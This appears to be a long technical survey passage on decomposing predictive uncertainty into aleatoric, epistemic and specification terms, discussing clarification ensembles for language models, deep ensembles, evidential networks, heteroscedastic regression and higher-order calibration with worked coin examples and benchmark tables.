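Hou, Liu and colleagues addressed this case in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2024). A language model writes several clarified versions Z of the question x, and the model under test answers each one. The entropy of the combined forecast then splits as follows:

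H(Y | x) = I(Y; Z | x) + E[H(Y | Z)]

This is the usual entropy split with the clarification in place of θ. Hou and colleagues call the first term, the variation across clarifications, aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the input, and they call the remaining entropy epistemic. In a 2026 method, Walha, Gruber and colleagues use a different measure of entropy but keep these labels.

Jayasekera and colleagues object that Hou and colleagues' split reverses the usual definitions, in which the entropy that remains after conditioning is aleatoric. Vashurin and colleagues argue that the remaining entropy may be plain randomness. Suppose someone asks a perfect predictor how a particular fair coin will land. The question needs no clarification, so Hou and colleagues' split counts the entire bit of entropy as epistemic, and a developer who trusted that label would try to improve the predictor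 when no improvement is possible.

Vashurin and colleagues argue that a single fixed model may have epistemic uncertainty even if it has no other term in which that uncertainty could appear. In their view, the lack of such a term shows only that a single model can't express it.

### A three-term split

Vashurin and colleagues separate the uncertainty that a clarification would remove from both randomness and ignorance. For a yes-or-no answer under squared loss, the derivation takes two steps. Let p_z be the true probability of "yes" if the user means question z, let p be the average of p_z over the possible meanings, and let q be the model's forecast. The expected squared error of q is

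p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

By the law of total variance, p(1 − p) is the average of p_z(1 − p_z) plus the variance of p_z. Therefore

expected squared error = E[p_Z(1 − p_Z)] + Var(p_Z) + (p − q)²

The three terms are residual aleatoric uncertainty, specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. A clarification removes the specification term on average, and a better model reduces the epistemic term. Nothing removes the residual aleatoric term, so the only way to avoid that risk is not to answer. The same derivation works for log loss and other scoring rules for which the true probabilities are the best forecast.

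The true probabilities are unknown, so the estimates use an ensemble. Each member θ serves as a candidate for the truth, and the ensemble's average forecast serves as q. If m(z, θ) is member θ's forecast for question z, the total variance splits into

E[m(Z, θ)(1 − m(Z, θ))] + E[Var(m(Z, θ) | θ)] + Var(E[m(Z, θ) | θ])

Suppose a user asks whether "the coin" will land heads, but there are two coins from the bag on the table. One has shown 7 heads in 10 flips and the other 3 heads in 10, and the user is equally likely to mean either. The forecast is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. The residual aleatoric variance is 0.2051, because both coins have the same posterior average of θ(1 − θ). The rest depends on whether we imagine learning the biases or the user's meaning first:

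| | Biases first | Meaning first |
|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | 0.2051 | 0.2051 |
| Specification | 0.0363 | 0.0278 |
| Epistemic | 0.0085 | 0.0171 |

Vashurin and colleagues' main version corresponds to the column "biases first". Its specification term is the average gain from a clarification for someone who already knows both biases. The expected gain from asking the user now is smaller, at 0.0278, because the predictor's variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.2222. The paper also lists this gain as a second version of the specification term and shows that, under squared or log loss, it is never larger than the first if the clarifications don't depend on θ.

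Pairs of questions and answers can't show how large the specification term is, just as one label per scan couldn't distinguish the two groups of X-rays. Estimating the term therefore needs a model of what users could mean, and any errors in that model will affect the estimate. If the clarifications are too similar to one another, the estimate will be too small.

### Detecting unclear questions

Vashurin and colleagues tested whether the specification term identifies unclear questions. They used two data sets. AmbigQA contains 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear factual questions. For CoQAR-U, they took 1,000 reading passages with questions and made a second copy of each passage without the sentences containing the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for every input, and when the answer had been removed, it made up plausible story details to replace the missing text.

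Two of the ensembles each consisted of five copies of a small Gemma 4 model, fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. The third combined four different models. The table shows how well each quantity separated unclear inputs from clear ones, again with 0.5 as chance. All the values use semantic entropy.

| | CoQAR-U, Gemma E2B | CoQAR-U, Gemma E4B | CoQAR-U, mixed | AmbigQA, Gemma E2B | AmbigQA, Gemma E4B | AmbigQA, mixed |
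|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.658 | 0.668 | 0.602 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.535 |
| Epistemic | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Total, with clarifications | 0.737 | 0.761 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| Total, original input only | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.502 | 0.487 | 0.500 |

The specification term scored highest in every column. But on CoQAR-U, the total entropy of the answers to the original input did nearly as well without any clarifications, probably because removing the answer from a passage makes the models less certain. The clarifications mattered more on AmbigQA, where total entropy did no better than chance. The models answered only 23% to 36% of the clear questions correctly, so they were often uncertain about those too.

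The specification term can be computed with a single model instead of an ensemble. It scored 0.77 or 0.78 on CoQAR-U and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA when computed with each of the four models in the mixed ensemble alone.

Generated clarifications are a poor substitute for asking the user. They raised the Gemma E2B ensemble's accuracy on the damaged passages from 34% to 46%, but it reached 87% on the intact passages. On AmbigQA, they also raised its accuracy on questions that were already clear, from 23% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Luna may have added facts to the clarifications that hinted at the answer. If so, the specification term partly measures the effect of those hints.

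The error-detection tests make the other two labels harder to interpret. On the clear AmbigQA questions, the residual aleatoric term predicted wrong answers with scores of 0.72 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 for the epistemic term. But a clear factual question has a fixed answer, so there should be almost no randomness, and most errors must come from epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues' label for the remaining entropy therefore fits better here. Vashurin and colleagues accept that label only when the intended question fully determines the answer, which is roughly true of these questions.

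The three-term split misclassifies this ignorance because the ensemble's members don't disagree enough. Copies of one model that differ only in the order of their fine-tuning data are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. If they all spread their probability over the same wrong answers, the formula counts that spread as aleatoric.

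## Ensembles and other samples of network weights

Vashurin and colleagues' ensembles follow a standard recipe, which treats the network's weights as the unknown θ in the law of total variance:

1. Obtain M networks with different weights.
2. Give them all the same input and let each output a mean and a variance.
3. Report the average of the variances as aleatoric.
4. Report the variance of the means as epistemic.

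Suppose three networks forecast the next flip of the coin that has shown 7 heads in 10 flips:

| Network | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.6667 | 0.2067 |

The aleatoric estimate is 0.2067. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the three means, 0.0156, and the two add up to the variance of the averaged forecast, 0.2222. These made-up networks come close to the exact values of 0.2051 aleatoric and 0.0171 epistemic because their forecasts are spread about as widely as the posterior. The parts would add up for any three networks, so the sum doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

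Even if the members were independent draws from the posterior, the variance of their M means would average (M − 1)/M of the true value. It would be a third too small with three networks and a tenth too small with ten. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten networks, but with the entropy version of the recipe.

### Where the networks come from

Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper used dropout, which switches off random units in a network at each training step. If dropout stays on after training, each run of the network gives a slightly different forecast. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) traces the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to that paper. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) still applies the same calculation to optical pulse measurements.

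Also in 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles. They trained several networks separately on the whole data set, each from different random starting weights. Depeweg and colleagues (2018) worked with networks that have an approximate posterior over their weights. *Position* credits them with both the variance and the entropy versions of the split, and counts almost 40,000 citations in total for the most prominent papers proposing methods of this kind.

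These sources of variation are not interchangeable. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every item in the training data leaves the distribution of forecasts unchanged. A dropout network fitted to 7 heads in 10 flips would therefore show the same spread after 70 heads in 100, although the exact epistemic variance falls from 0.0171 to 0.0021. Osband and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and later methods tune the dropout rate to the data. The members of a deep ensemble share one data set, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how the forecasts would have changed with a different sample.

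### Weights and the latent parameter

For a network trained once on a single data set, the weights correspond to θ and the data set to the context. The posterior over functions of the input narrows as the data set grows. For a meta-trained predictor, both the weights that would give the best forecasts across all coins and the bias of the current coin are unknown.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two. Let g be the network's forecast mean and μ the Bayes-optimal one. For a fixed context, the expected squared distance between the forecast and the true mean is

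E[(m(θ) − g)² | D] = (μ − g)² + Var(m(θ) | D)

The cross term vanishes because m(θ) − μ averages to zero over the posterior. Wakayama and Suzuki average both remaining terms over contexts and call the first the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance. If a network forecasts 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 flips, its squared gap is 0.0011 and the epistemic variance is still 0.0171. More training can remove the squared gap, but only more flips of this coin reduce the epistemic variance.

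They also bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example in its context equal weight. With N training sequences of length p and m learned features, the error from limited training data is at most of order m/(pN) + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. The error from what the network can't represent adds a further term, which shrinks as m grows. Neither error affects the posterior variance, which would be the same for every network.

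Disagreement between networks is part of the Bayes gap. By the identity that Futami and colleagues use, the members' average squared gap equals the squared gap of their averaged forecast plus the variance among their forecasts. The recipe uses only that variance as its epistemic estimate, so it leaves out any gap the members share. The estimate also doesn't include the posterior variance of the coin's bias. If three well-trained networks forecast 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67, the recipe would give an epistemic variance of 0.00002 instead of 0.0171 and count nearly all the variance as aleatoric.

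### Disagreement that vanishes with training

Young proves this for any ensemble size. The theorem assumes that the Bayes-optimal forecast is the unique optimum among the forecasts the networks can represent, and that training converges to it from every random start. The result covers any bounded, continuous measure of disagreement that is zero when the members agree, including the variance of the means and the entropy version. As training continues, the members approach the same forecast, so the measure goes to zero. The true epistemic term does not change, because it depends only on the problem.

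The experiment used the noisy two-region example, in which labels in region 1 match a hidden bit 90% of the time and the context comes only from region 0. The bit is 0 or 1 equally often across training tasks, so forecasting 50% minimizes every network's expected log loss. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The entropy-based estimate averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true value was 0.3681 nats throughout.

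The early figure comes from the random starting weights, so it is closer to the truth only by accident. If an ensemble sampled the posterior correctly, each member would forecast 10% or 90% with equal probability. Either forecast has a worse expected log loss than 50%, so ordinary training removes the disagreement that the estimate depends on.

### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Collapse requires training data that determine the best forecast. When a large network is fitted once to a small data set, the data do not determine the best forecast, because many settings of the network's weights fit the data perfectly. Young's second theorem covers this case for a linear model with more weights than observations and no noise.

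In an ensemble of two-weight models, Y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each member is trained on a single observation with inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. Each member's forecast for the test input (0, 1) is therefore its starting value of w₂. If the starting weights have variance α², the forecasts do too, whereas Bayesian inference with a prior variance of τ² for each weight would give τ². With τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the correct epistemic variance when α = 0.1 and a hundred times the correct value when α = 10.

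In the general case, the ensemble's variance at a test input x is α² times the squared length of the part of x that the training inputs leave undetermined. The exact posterior variance is τ² times the same squared length. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 observations and ensembles of 256 members, varying the starting scale α over two and a half orders of magnitude. The formula's median error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance matched the exact posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

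In this model, the ratio α²/τ² is the same at every test input, so the ensemble ranks the inputs correctly and one constant would correct the scale. Young's conclusion that disagreement follows the training procedure rather than the epistemic term is therefore too harsh here. *JUCAL* fits such a constant for classifiers. It multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble's average logits by one number, sharpens or flattens every member's forecast by another, and picks the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data. On text classification tasks, this cut log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods.

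The constant can't restore the collapsed spread of a meta-trained ensemble. Held-out log loss depends only on the averaged forecast, so if that forecast is already Bayes-optimal, making the members' forecasts differ more doesn't improve the loss.

### Ensembles built as posterior samples

Ensembles can recover the epistemic term if each member is a draw from the posterior. Osband and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such draws. For each member, they add fresh noise to the observed outcomes, draw a random set of weights from the prior, and fit the noisy data with a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the fitted weights are an exact sample from the posterior.

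The weighing scale example shows why. The noise variance and the prior variance are both 4, and there are three readings. Each member's estimate is therefore the plain average of four numbers: the three readings, each with its added noise, and one draw from the prior. Each number has variance 4 across members, so the average has variance 4 × 4/16 = 1, which equals the epistemic variance after three readings.

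For deep networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a second form, called a randomised prior function. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a random network that stays fixed during training. The trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part where there are data, but elsewhere the fixed parts keep the members' predictions different. These differences matter when an agent is exploring an environment and has not yet found any reward. Without priors, the members may all learn to predict zero reward even in places the agent has never been, which gives it no reason to go there.

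With deep networks, the samples are no longer exact, and the choice of random prior function affects the result. In a regression test in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training points when the prior function was an ordinary network. With a different kind of prior function, the uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data. Haq instead draws the weights from a distribution that depends on the input. On simple step-shaped and quadratic curves, this method's variance rose more outside the training range than an ensemble's did.

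Randomised priors repair ensembles whose members are fitted to the present data, but they would not by themselves do the same for an ensemble of meta-trained predictors. Meta-training supplies a huge number of sequences like the present one, so the trainable parts would learn to cancel the priors on those sequences too, and every member would again forecast two thirds after 7 heads in 10 flips. Each member would have to represent a sample of the coin's bias, and long rollouts from a single network provide such samples.

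### Weight uncertainty in transformers that learn in context

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) applied the recipe to predictors that have both unknowns. They trained transformers on arithmetic problems in which z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The latent parameter is the pair (a, b), which stays the same within a sequence and has to be inferred from up to 32 worked examples. Qchohi and Rossi sampled weights from two approximate posteriors, one covering all the weights and the other only the last layer, and used the entropy split.

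With both methods, accuracy rose as the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, the aleatoric estimate fell and then leveled off, and the epistemic estimate rose before dropping sharply.

In this task, a, b, x and y determine z completely, so the true aleatoric uncertainty given a and b is zero at every context length. The uncertainty that fell as examples came in was about a and b. Each sampled network already spreads its prediction over the values of a and b that remain possible, so the recipe counts this spread as aleatoric.

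A second test replaced some of the answers in the context with random numbers but left the test question clean. Both estimates rose. Qchohi and Rossi find this slightly surprising, because one might expect corrupted examples to raise mainly the epistemic estimate. That expectation is right for the true quantities when the latent parameter is a and b. These two numbers still fully determine the answer to the test question, so all of the added uncertainty is epistemic. The aleatoric estimate rose because each sampled network's predictive distribution became wider.

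The epistemic estimate did work as a measure of uncertainty about the weights. Transformers trained on few pairs of a and b tended to memorise them, and their epistemic estimates were high. The estimate dropped sharply with 256 or 512 training pairs, roughly where the networks began to solve problems with new pairs. It also fell sharply during training, around the time a network moved from memorising to generalising, so a developer could use it to detect that change without knowing the right answers.

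### Do the two estimates move independently?

Most tests of the recipe use image classifiers, for which the true split is unknown. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and tested whether their aleatoric and epistemic estimates differ in practice. For the twelve methods that produce a distribution over forecasts, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

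Some correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data. To estimate how much, they compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement between human labellers and found a correlation of at most 0.45. That figure is probably too low to be an upper limit on the unavoidable correlation, because the labellers' disagreement is a noisy measure. Almost all the methods' aleatoric estimates, which are meant to match that disagreement, had a correlation with it of only 0.37 to 0.46. The estimates are also correlated for an arithmetical reason, since when a classifier is nearly certain of a label, the total uncertainty is close to zero and both parts must be too.

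de Jong and colleagues object to the test itself. If the true quantities are correlated, accurate estimates of them have to be correlated as well. They change one kind of uncertainty at a time instead. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling a share of the training labels should change only the aleatoric one.

No method fully passed the tests. On small photographs, the aleatoric estimates rose as the data set grew for every type of network, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor's aleatoric estimate would stay constant on average. Shuffling the labels raised the epistemic estimate strongly in the version based on Kendall and Gal's separate variance output, but only slightly in the entropy version. For an ensemble trained on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests but the aleatoric estimate failed.

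However, even a perfect predictor that gives the exact split would fail the shuffling test, because the test requires the epistemic variance to stay constant when noise increases. Noisier observations carry less information, so noise should raise the epistemic part as well as the aleatoric part. For example, if the scale's noise variance rises from 4 to 16, the epistemic variance after three readings rises from 1 to 2.3.

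Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid these difficulties by using data whose true uncertainty is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables and simulated numerical outcomes from known priors with known noise, so they could compute the posterior for each case. Their main target is the expected squared error that Wakayama and Suzuki split into the posterior variance and the squared gap between the deployed forecast and the posterior mean. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimates and this target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. For aleatoric estimates, the correlation with the true noise ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method tracked the posterior variance better than the full target, as expected, because the estimates can't detect the gap.

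The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42. The corresponding estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with ensembles and 0.50 with dropout. By this measure, the estimates are much less mixed than the ImageNet figures suggested, but the new benchmark covers only regression, where a network has a separate output for the noise.

Low correlation doesn't make the estimates accurate either. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods ranked differently by how little their estimates were entangled than by accuracy. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate sets of parameters for the two estimates, one to predict reducible errors and the other to predict persistent disagreement about labels. The correlation fell substantially on five benchmarks, but the better evidence for the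 method is that the first estimate also responded to the amount of data and the second to the ambiguity of the labels.

Many papers test epistemic estimates by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, and Wizgall and colleagues show how much the results depend on which inputs are chosen. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The methods that did best against the known posteriors also did best here, scoring about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But red wines are so far from white ones that a simple distance measure did equally well. Among wines matched for distance from the training data, those same methods scored only about 0.54, and an ensemble scored highest, at 0.67.

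### Networks that output the epistemic term directly

Running ten networks takes a lot of compute, so some methods train one network to output both parts of the variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes two families of these methods. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over label probabilities, and a large total of these parameters represents a lot of evidence. For the coin, the right output after 7 heads in 10 flips would be 8 and 4, the parameters of the Beta posterior. Prior networks output the same kind of parameters but also train on unfamiliar inputs, for which they learn to give a spread-out distribution.

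The difficulty lies in the training signal. The data contain labels, never the correct distribution over probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analyse losses that draw a probability θ from the network's reported distribution Q, score it against the label, and average over the draws. With squared loss and a mean of μ, the result is

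average of (Y − θ)² = (Y − μ)² + Var(θ)

Any epistemic variance in the network's output raises the loss without reducing it elsewhere. The loss is therefore lowest when the output is a single point, whatever the sample size. After 7 heads in 10 flips, that point is 0.7 and the epistemic variance is zero. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including log loss.

The usual remedy adds a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from a uniform distribution, to the loss for each training example. Bengs and colleagues prove that the remedy fails if λ is too large, because the spread then never vanishes, and also if λ is too small, because the network is certain from the start. For the coin, the report that minimises the penalised log loss has an exact formula. If a fraction f of the flips are heads, it is

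Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

With f = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 this is Beta(8, 4), the correct posterior for ten flips. But the formula doesn't include the number of flips, so 70 heads in 100 flips would also give Beta(8, 4), with more than eight times the correct variance. To correct this, λ should be 1/n for n flips, so someone has to supply the amount of evidence that the network's output was supposed to indicate. For photographs, where nearly every input is unique, it isn't clear what n would be.

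In Bengs and colleagues' simulations, the spread of the reported distribution shrinks with more coin flips. Their figures match the results of counting the penalty once for the whole data set instead of once per flip. Counting it once is Bayesian updating with a rescaled loss, and λ still sets the width. For a fair coin after 100,000 flips, the entropy of the reported distribution was 1.6 bits with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits with λ = 10.

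The benchmarks fit this analysis. An evidential network and DEUP, which predicts a model's excess error directly, came last among the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues compared with known posteriors. In the ImageNet tests, evidential methods were better than the others at predicting which answers were wrong, but a method can do well on that task by estimating total uncertainty well.

Bengs and colleagues' proof covers losses that compare the report with one label at a time. They note that scoring the report against the true probabilities would reward concentration around them, but ordinary data never include those probabilities. Simulated training data can include them, because the program that draws coins from the bag can output each coin's bias along with its flips. A network can then learn to forecast the bias itself from the flips. The best forecast under log loss is the exact posterior,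 for the same reason that the posterior predictive distribution is the best forecast of the next flip. If the biases are unknown but each coin can be flipped twice more, scoring the network on both flips jointly also rewards the correct epistemic variance, as in Johnson and colleagues' training on pairs.

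## Estimating the aleatoric part when the model is wrong

An aleatoric estimate can also be wrong because the model is misspecified, meaning that no value of the latent parameter describes the real process. The aleatoric term then includes the modelling error.

Suppose a machine prints heads or tails and repeats its previous output with probability 0.9. A predictor models the outputs as independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, starting from a uniform prior. In the long run, half the outputs are heads, so the forecast settles at 50%. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the total variance is 0.25 and the epistemic variance is 0.25/1003, or about 0.0002, so almost all the variance counts as aleatoric.

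Someone who knew the rule and the last output would forecast heads at either 90% or 10%, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The predictor forecasts 50%, so its variance is 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the squared distance between its forecast and the correct one, 0.4². More outputs only make the predictor more certain that the bias is one half.

As in Young's two-region example, a calibration check does not detect the error. Counting repetitions would, since about 900 of 1,000 outputs match the one before, compared with about 500 for independent flips. But the predictor's posterior covers only the coin's bias, so neither term of the split reflects this count. The epistemic variance is too small even as a measure of uncertainty about the long-run share of heads. Because neighbouring outputs are correlated, the share of heads in long records has about nine times the variance it would have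 with independent flips.

### The missing bias term

The expected squared error of a forecast is the true noise variance plus the squared bias. For the machine, this is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A predictor can't compute its bias from its own posterior.

*Position* argues that this bias is part of epistemic uncertainty, but that common methods leave it out of the epistemic estimate and let it inflate the aleatoric one. It distinguishes two sources. Approximation error arises when the model can't represent the truth, as with the machine. Estimation bias arises when the model could, but limited data and regularisation (training penalties that favour simpler functions) keep it from learning the truth. Large networks can approximate almost any function, so *Position* considers estimation bias the more neglected problem.

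Its main example is a curve that oscillates rapidly at small inputs, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth at large inputs, where there is a lot of noise. An ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the oscillations. In that region, its aleatoric estimate was too high, and its epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks all made the same error.

The paper recommends checking for bias on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. But an ensemble with widely scattered starting weights can greatly overestimate epistemic variance, so its estimate isn't always a lower bound.

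In *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Li, Qiu and Shi similarly object that the usual variance split mixes noise with misspecification, because both of its terms use only the model's outputs. They instead divide the expected risk into four parts: model variance, model bias, optimal spread and Bayes risk. The Bayes risk is the loss of the best possible predictor, which is 0.09 for the machine.

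Adding a bias term to the formula doesn't make the bias measurable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines a predictor's discrepancy as its expected loss on evaluation data minus the dispersion of those data, here 0.25 − 0.09. We can estimate the 0.25 from fresh outputs of the machine, but the 0.09 is the true noise, the quantity we are trying to estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues face the same difficulty with a decomposition that includes bias. Its aleatoric term is the Bayes risk of the real process, which is unknown, so their estimators use the model's own average entropy instead.

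### Fitting the noise variance by maximum likelihood

For numerical outcomes, a network often outputs both a mean μ and a variance v for each input. Training usually assumes Gaussian noise and minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for an outcome y is, up to a constant,

½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

The derivative with respect to v is (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²). If the mean stays fixed, the average loss is therefore lowest when v equals the average squared residual:

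best v = true noise variance + (true mean − μ)²

If the noise variance is 1 and the mean is off by 2, the best v is 5. (*Position* gives a formula that adds the noise variance to the full squared residual, which counts the noise twice.)

The inflated variance also makes the model correct its mean more slowly. The derivative with respect to μ is (μ − y)/v, so in this example the corrections are a fifth as large as with v = 1. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses this effect in data sets where some outcomes are much rarer than others.

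The slowdown can be severe. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network fitted the wave within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted part of the wave badly after ten million.

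Suppose the network predicts a flat line through the middle of the wave. The average squared residual is 0.08 + 0.0001, so the fitted variance is about 800 times the true noise variance. An error of a given size in this region has about 1/800 of the influence on training that it would have where the fit is perfect. As the fit improves on the rest of the curve, the fitted variance there shrinks and errors there gain influence, so the region the network hasn't learned has a shrinking share of the influence on training.

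Reducing the influence of noisy points helps if the noise is real. But in a data set of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points that had almost no influence on the network's training were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by v^β but treats v^β as a constant when computing the derivatives. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes (μ − y)/v^(1 − β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They recommend β = 0.5, which reduces the factor of 800 in the example to about 28.

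Other researchers have changed the training. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) requires the predicted mean to be at least as accurate as that of a network trained without a variance output. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) tests a network that outputs μ/v and −1/v, up to constant factors, instead of the mean μ and variance v. This stabilises training but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

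A variance output doesn't always harm the mean prediction. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a variance output to three networks that forecast electricity prices, using β-NLL for the Gaussian versions. The forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%. Cataldo notes that earlier tests on four smaller networks, none of them for time series, had the opposite result, and that nobody yet knows when to expect which result.

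### When the fitted variance is too small

A large network can also underestimate the aleatoric variance. If its predicted mean passes through every training point, all the residuals are zero and the likelihood keeps increasing as v shrinks towards zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) therefore calls maximum likelihood ill-posed for such models and studies how to regularise both the mean and the variance.

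*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the variance after the mean. It trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes it, and then uses held-out data to fit a simple function that predicts the variance from several of the network's internal layers. The held-out residuals aren't artificially small, because the network never trained on those points. Using several layers matters because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise by its last layer.

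In tests on small molecules, this method had the best likelihood for most of the predicted properties. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for one measure of internal energy was −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best network that learned both outputs together. For polarisability, β-NLL did better, at −1.40 against −1.04. Jordahn and colleagues generally didn't see the slow corrections that earlier papers describe. Many older methods worked well in their tests if training continued until the mean had converged and the variance was then rescaled using held-out data.

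Fitting the variance on held-out data corrects a variance that is too small, but it doesn't separate noise from error in the mean. Jordahn and colleagues point out that the fitted variance includes the whole residual, all of which is then counted as aleatoric. It is closer to a total variance, so adding an ensemble's disagreement to it can count part of the epistemic variance twice.

### The cost of subtraction

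Several methods estimate one part of the variance and subtract it from the total to get the other. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, the total variance is p(1 − p), and a small error δ in p changes that total by about (1 − 2p)δ.

After 7 heads in 10 flips, p is 2/3, so an error of 0.01 in p shifts the total variance by 0.0033. This is less than 2% of the aleatoric variance, 0.2051, but a fifth of the epistemic variance, 0.0171. The problem grows as the context gets longer. After 1,000 flips with the same forecast, the epistemic variance is 0.0002, and the shift is about 15 times that. Training does little to remove such errors, because log loss penalises them only weakly.

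Any error in the part estimated first also passes in full to the other part. If the aleatoric estimate for the coin is 10% too high, subtracting it from the total gives an epistemic variance of −0.0034.

For TabPFN, Fortini and colleagues instead subtract the epistemic part from the total variance. This gives a smaller relative error in the aleatoric estimate if the forecast is slightly off. But any epistemic variance that their estimate misses is counted as aleatoric, and so is the predictor's modelling error.

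### What repeated outcomes provide

Two outcomes from the same context measure the noise without any model. Suppose someone could reset the machine to its present state and run it again. The two next outputs would differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of that is 0.09, the true noise variance. In general, if Y and Y′ are independent outcomes from the same context, then

½ E[(Y − Y′)²] = Var(Y)

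because the mean cancels in the difference. Wizgall and colleagues use the absolute difference in the same way for a loss that compares cumulative distributions. Its aleatoric term is ½ E|Y − Y′|, which equals σ/√π for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The same pairs also measure the modelling error. Johnson and colleagues use a product, here (Y − 0.5)(Y′ − 0.5), which averages 0.4² = 0.16. But estimating the noise variance of 0.09 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 460 pairs.

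### Higher-order calibration

Few data sets have hundreds of outcomes for each input, so Ahdritz and colleagues pool inputs that receive the same prediction. Their predictor outputs a distribution over possible outcome probabilities instead of a single probability. They call the predictor higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities across the group's inputs. The aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over the group, and the epistemic estimate equals the true spread of the probabilities within it.

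The model forecasts a 50% chance of heads in all the machine's contexts, so they form one group. The true probability of heads is 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half. A higher-order calibrated predictor would give these two values equal weight, which makes the aleatoric variance 0.09 and the epistemic variance 0.16. The epistemic part then includes the modelling error, although collecting more outputs without changing the model wouldn't reduce that error.

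Their simplest procedure works with an existing classifier:

1. Sort a set of calibration inputs into groups by the classifier's forecast.
2. Collect k independent labels for each input.
3. Convert each input's k labels into frequencies, such as 80% cat and 20% dog.
4. For a new input, report the collection of frequencies found in its group.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on photographs with at least 50 human labels each and on pictures of faces with ten labels for the emotion shown. They used half of the 10,000 photographs for calibration and half for testing, and sorted them into 100 groups. The table shows the average error of the aleatoric estimate, measured as entropy.

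| Labels per calibration image | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not available |

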